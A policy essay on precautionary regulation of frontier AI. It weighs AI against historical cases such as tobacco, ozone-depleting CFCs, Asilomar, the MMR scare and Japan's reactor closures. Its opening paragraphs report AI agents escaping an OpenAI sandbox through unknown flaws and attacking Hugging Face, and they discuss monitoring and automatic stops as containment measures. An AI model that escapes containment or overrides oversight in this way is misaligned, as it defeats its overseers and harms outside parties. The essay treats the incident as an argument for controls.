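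A containment standard would have had the best chance of preventing the attack if it covered more than the sandbox. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and an inspector might well have approved it too, because the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. A useful standard would have assumed that agents might escape, and could have required monitoring of every agent that uses tools and an automatic stop when staff cannot explain an alert. On OpenAI's figures, the monitoring would have given staff more than a day to act. The automatic stop would have ended the June run, which on-call staff allowed to continue.

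Since August, OpenAI has expected staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The run of 20 September reportedly lasted two hours, which is a reason to make the pause automatic and have someone outside the company check that it works. OpenAI says its new controls have taken substantial engineering effort and delayed its research. But a government could defend a containment standard without estimating the risk of extinction, because the kind of harm it would prevent has already happened to Hugging Face.

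## Comparisons with earlier technologies

The attack on Hugging Face supports rules against attacks of roughly that size. People who want protection against something much worse have no AI disaster to cite, so they often cite other technologies. They argue that an earlier technology shared some feature with AI, that early action or delay had a known result, and that governments should therefore apply the same lesson to AI. This argument works only if the shared feature helped to produce the result. For example, tobacco companies once knew more about their products than regulators did, as AI companies do now, and this matters if secrecy delayed the regulation of cigarettes.

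### The cases in the California report

The most influential comparisons are in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), SB 53 seeks to implement the report's recommendations. The report makes most of its historical argument through three long case studies, on internet security, tobacco and energy.

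Engineers designed the early internet for a small community of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself to between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. He had only wanted to count the machines, but he could not stop the program. The California report says that researchers had identified the weaknesses decades earlier, and that the internet's security flaws were entrenched by the time it became a commercial network. It concludes that governments should build safety into a technology while its design can still be changed.

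The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) calls this bad history. The internet's basic protocol did not exist in 1968, two decades before the worm. The California draft's main evidence of an early warning is a 1976 article on computer crime that blamed disorganised operating systems. Nobody then could have known that a research project would become a global public network, let alone which rules would secure it. The review also notes that a rival set of network standards, which governments helped to develop, failed while the internet spread. The final California report kept the claim about decades.

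The objection about hindsight is strong, and the comparison with the internet has another weakness. The internet's early design persisted because every machine had to use the same protocols to communicate. AI models don't need to be compatible with one another like this, and a developer can replace one within months. But the Internet Governance Project accepts that regulators can look three or four years ahead, and some AI warnings concern a shorter period, such as Amodei's fear of a larger swarm of agents in the next six to twelve months.

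The energy case has better evidence of an early warning. In 1968, a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. The California report concludes that outsiders should check what companies say about their own risks, but it also says the companies' findings agreed with those of independent academics. Governments could already read the main result, so it is unclear how much sooner they would have acted if they had also seen the companies' files.

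The report also briefly describes three cases in which regulation worked. Pesticide makers must submit toxicity studies, but regulators can grant conditional approvals and emergency exemptions. Building codes prescribe even the height of stairs, but builders still put up houses every day. American law has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, and the belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year without making cars less useful.

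These cases support some AI rules better than others. Unlike a pause on frontier training, a filter that blocks instructions for making a virus resembles a seat belt, because most users don't have to think about it. Building codes reached their present balance through "significant trial and error", according to the report, but no government can use that method on an irreversible catastrophe.

More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Some objected that AI companies, unlike tobacco and oil companies, publish safety reports and invite testing. The report states in response that AI companies may have different motives. Others wanted cases in which policy had failed. The final version still has no example of a government restricting something harmless, so readers can't learn from it how often that happens or what the consequences are.

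Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* criticizes the California report from the other direction, comparing Newsom's decision to commission it with the delaying tactics of tobacco companies. The comparison is harsh, since a law followed within months. The complaint about liability is stronger. Lawsuits brought the tobacco companies' hidden research to light, yet the California report mostly treats litigation as an expense that early disclosure would avoid.

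### Real dangers and false ones

A warning may be right or wrong, and a government may act on it early or wait. A fair use of history should include cases of all four combinations.

Tobacco was a real danger, and governments acted on it late. By the early 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society reported a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. The US Surgeon General formally accepted the link in 1964. Two years later, the first federal rule required each packet to carry one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that wording, and against a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 52 states and territories, at a cost of $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

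Tobacco is a poor example of acting before proof, though advocates of precaution often cite it, because governments delayed for years after the evidence was good. The case is a warning about industry pressure, and a critic of precaution could accept all of it without changing their view.

The regulation of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, is a much better precedent for precaution. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had yet observed the damage. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve production of the main CFCs, shortly before the results of an Antarctic expedition established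 the cause of the hole. They later strengthened the treaty to phase out CFCs completely, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had options between inaction and a ban. They began with a limited cut in CFCs and a schedule for reviewing the science, and governments tightened the restrictions as evidence accumulated. Banning CFC sprays also cost little, because manufacturers could use other propellants or a pump. Some later substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments then had to restrict too.

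Regulators restricted genetically modified crops over a danger that researchers have not found. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, largely because of fears about health and the environment. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food, though they did find that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers. The restriction also caused diplomatic friction, and Dialogue Earth mentions leaked cables in which American officials urged retaliation against the EU.

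The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine belongs in the remaining group, where governments did not restrict a technology and the feared harm did not occur. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how campaigners called for the vaccine's withdrawal while health agencies kept recommending it. Large studies then found no link, and ten of the twelve authors withdrew their support for the original finding. Vaccination in Britain still fell because many parents avoided the vaccine as a precaution.

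The vaccine case is awkward for the view that a credible-looking study should be enough to trigger a restriction. Withdrawing the vaccine would have exposed children to measles, which doctors already knew was dangerous. The health agencies were also cautious, but they weighed the possible risk of the vaccine against the risk of measles.

### Asilomar

In 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying cancer genes might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to defer the most dangerous experiments and let most of the others resume, with containment matched to each experiment's estimated danger.

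The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them after years of experiments produced no sign of the feared harm, and by the early 1980s most of the research was exempt.

In hindsight Asilomar was at least partly a false alarm, but the initial halt lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments. Biologists used the time to plan safeguards, such as weakened strains of bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. This meets Amodei's condition for a worthwhile delay.

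The biologists had advantages that AI companies lack. Hardly anyone was yet selling products made with the technique, and the government paid for much of the research, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. The meeting dealt with accidents by careful people, and its containment rules would have done little to stop someone who wanted to cause harm.

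### How many alarms were false?

Single cases cannot show whether governments more often neglect dangers or take unnecessary precautions. The best-known attempt to count comes from the European Environment Agency (EEA), whose first collection of case histories, in 2001, contained only dangers that governments had neglected. Its editors had invited industry to suggest examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. For a second collection, Hansen and Tickner searched for such examples themselves. Their review builds on *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

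They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts from industry and elsewhere, and listed 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected danger and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the danger did not exist. To judge the evidence, they relied first on international scientific panels, then national ones, then journal articles.

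Of the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner examined, only four proved to be false alarms. In about a third, the danger was real, as with acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. The rest failed for other reasons. In some, nobody had regulated, as with MMR. In others, critics had ignored part of the danger, or the main difficulty was trading one risk against another. They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced.

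The four accepted cases are an odd collection:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole American population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that officials wrongly believed caused cancer in people.
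- The Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

Only the last two limited a product or technology. The swine flu programme used a technology as the precaution, and it injured people. It also shows that acting on what turns out to be a false alarm can be reasonable. In every earlier case officials knew of, a major epidemic had followed the appearance of a new flu strain. The programme's budget was $135 million, and the epidemic of 1968 had cost $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination could have prevented all of that cost, the programme was worth its budget if the chance of such an epidemic was more than about 3.5 percent. One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. That would have preserved much of the protection and spared people the side effects if the epidemic never came, but the programme's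 leaders feared that distribution would take too long.

The count of four false positives depends heavily on the definition. A critic writing for Cambridge Network objects to the requirement that officials must have taken preventive action. The requirement is reasonable in a study of regulation, but it leaves out the children who missed their vaccinations. Requiring high confidence also builds a burden of proof into the count, because it is so hard to get evidence that something is harmless. At the time of the review, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

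The share of precautionary rules that are mistakes could be higher than the 5 percent implied by four out of 88. If roughly 29 of the dangers were real and four were not, false alarms made up 12 percent of those two groups. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and governments had acted on each of them, the share would be 53 percent. Unsettled cases can change. Hansen and Tickner called the evidence on mobile phones unsettled in 2013, but a review for the World Health Organization concluded in 2024 that they probably do not cause brain cancer.

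The review shows that many stories of foolish regulation are wrong. Acid rain, for instance, is a bad example for critics of AI rules to cite as a panic.

### The deaths after Japan closed its reactors

Precaution can do harm even when the danger is real, a case that the EEA's definition of a false alarm excludes. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan closed its nuclear reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that people used less electricity as prices rose, and that more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

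The researchers separated the effect of prices from other changes by comparing regions where prices rose by different amounts. For 21 large cities, they estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014. They compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and concluded that closing the reactors had probably killed more people than the accident. The cities held about 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national total would be nearly 4,600 if the rest of the country responded in the same way.

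The finding that higher electricity prices caused deaths is more secure than the comparison with deaths from the disaster. Official counts of deaths linked to the disaster in Fukushima prefecture have since passed 2,000, which is more than the estimated deaths from higher prices in the cities studied but fewer than the national extrapolation. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), published two years later, still reports the cold-weather result but no longer mentions the precautionary principle in its title or the comparison in its abstract.

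The comparison is also the wrong one for judging the decision to close the other reactors. The closure could only prevent a future accident, so the deaths it caused should be compared with the deaths it might have prevented. On the national figure, the closure would have caused more deaths than it prevented even if it had been certain to prevent a second accident like Fukushima. But if the government feared an accident that would kill 100,000 people, the closure would have saved lives on balance if it reduced the chance of one by more than 4.6 percentage points. The worked example on AI uses the same calculation.

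The government was also urging people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different savings targets and found additional deaths mainly on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. The two studies agree that using less electricity killed people, but they identify different causes and seasons. Some of the harm therefore came from how the government handled the shortage. It could have kept the reactors closed and still told elderly people to leave the air conditioning on, or helped them with their heating bills.

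Neither study counts deaths from the additional air pollution, which would make the closure look worse. The closest parallel for AI would be an order to switch off models that hospitals or power companies already rely on. A pause on training new models would leave existing services running, so the harm would be lost improvements, which nobody could count from death records.

### Disasters and panics are both biased samples

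People remember a warning when ignoring it led to disaster, or when heeding it led to an expensive response that seemed unnecessary. They forget the many warnings that everyone ignored without harm. Successful precautions can also be mistaken for unnecessary ones. If the Montreal Protocol had taken effect before anyone saw damage to the ozone layer, some people would now call the warnings about CFCs a false alarm.

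Each collection of cases in this debate is biased by how its cases were chosen. The editors of the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* asked the author of each history when the first credible scientific warning had appeared. If the cases are all disasters, that question will nearly always turn up a warning that someone should have heeded, but it can't show how many equally credible warnings at the time were wrong. Hansen and Tickner started from the other side's stories, most of which came from a handful of publications, including two written to expose health scares. Their list could not include mistaken rules that nobody had complained about in print.

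A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of case studies can distort the record. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are right. Governments act on half of the correct warnings and a fifth of the wrong ones, so they miss 50 real dangers and restrict 180 harmless things. Historians later write about 40 of the missed dangers, because people died, and about 18 of the needless restrictions. Their readers would think that governments miss real dangers about twice as often as they restrict harmless things, when needless restrictions are actually more than three times as common as missed dangers. If historians preferred to write about needless restrictions, readers would get the opposite impression from the same events.

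Better research would choose the warnings before looking at how they turned out. Researchers could list every health or environmental hazard reported in a scientific journal in 1970, then record what governments did and what happened. Even an accurate count of missed dangers and false alarms would not settle which mistake is worse, since one missed danger on the scale of tobacco can outweigh many unnecessary warning labels.

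### How closely the cases resemble AI

Four features affected how well precaution worked in these cases: whether people could measure the danger, whether they could reverse the harm, how many organisations regulators had to control, and what could replace the restricted product.

| Case | Could people measure the danger? | Could they reverse the harm? | Who had to comply? | Was there a substitute? |
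|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Yes, from death rates | Partly, since quitting lowers the risk | A few large companies | Nobody needed one |
| CFCs | Yes, with instruments | Slowly, over decades | A small number of chemical companies | Yes, within years |
| Modified crops | Mostly, in trials | Difficult once genes spread | A few seed companies and many farmers | Conventional crops |
| MMR vaccine | Yes, in large studies | No, for any child harmed | Health agencies | None as good |
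| Recombinant DNA | Poorly at first | Perhaps not after an escape | Laboratories, many with public funding | Weakened bacteria |
| Japan's reactors | Partly, from past accidents | Only partly, after an accident | A handful of power companies | Fossil fuel, at a cost |
| Frontier AI | Some abilities, but not the chance of catastrophe | Not if copies of a model are public | A few developers now, probably many more soon | Older models, for some uses |

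No earlier case matches AI on all four points, and the closeness of the match depends on the danger in question. Biological misuse resembles the older cases fairly closely, because researchers can run trials with and without a model, much as they did with the vaccine. Loss of control is harder to compare because no instrument can measure how close an AI system is to escaping human control, whereas chemists could measure chlorine in the air and calculate its effect on ozone. Recombinant DNA in 1974 is a closer comparison. Biologists chose a short halt followed by graded containment, which they could relax as they learned more.

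Advocates' best argument from history is that some harms are hard to reverse. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so waiting for visible damage meant accepting much more of it. A model with downloadable weights raises the same problem. A model that a company runs on its own computers is more like a nuclear reactor, because the company can switch it off. Shutdowns can also be reversed, and the OECD notes that Japan has since reopened some of its nuclear plants.

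A treaty that binds a few chemical companies is easier to police than one that binds hundreds of laboratories. Analysts expect the number of AI models above the legal threshold to grow quickly, which favours acting soon. The California report makes the related point that a state can regulate its own buildings and cars, but software crosses borders as easily as CFCs did.

The ozone comparison is weakest on substitutes. Countries could accept the Montreal Protocol partly because other chemicals would keep their refrigerators working. If frontier AI development were paused, a company would have no substitute for the next model on tasks that only that model could do. It would lose much less on tasks that existing models already do well.
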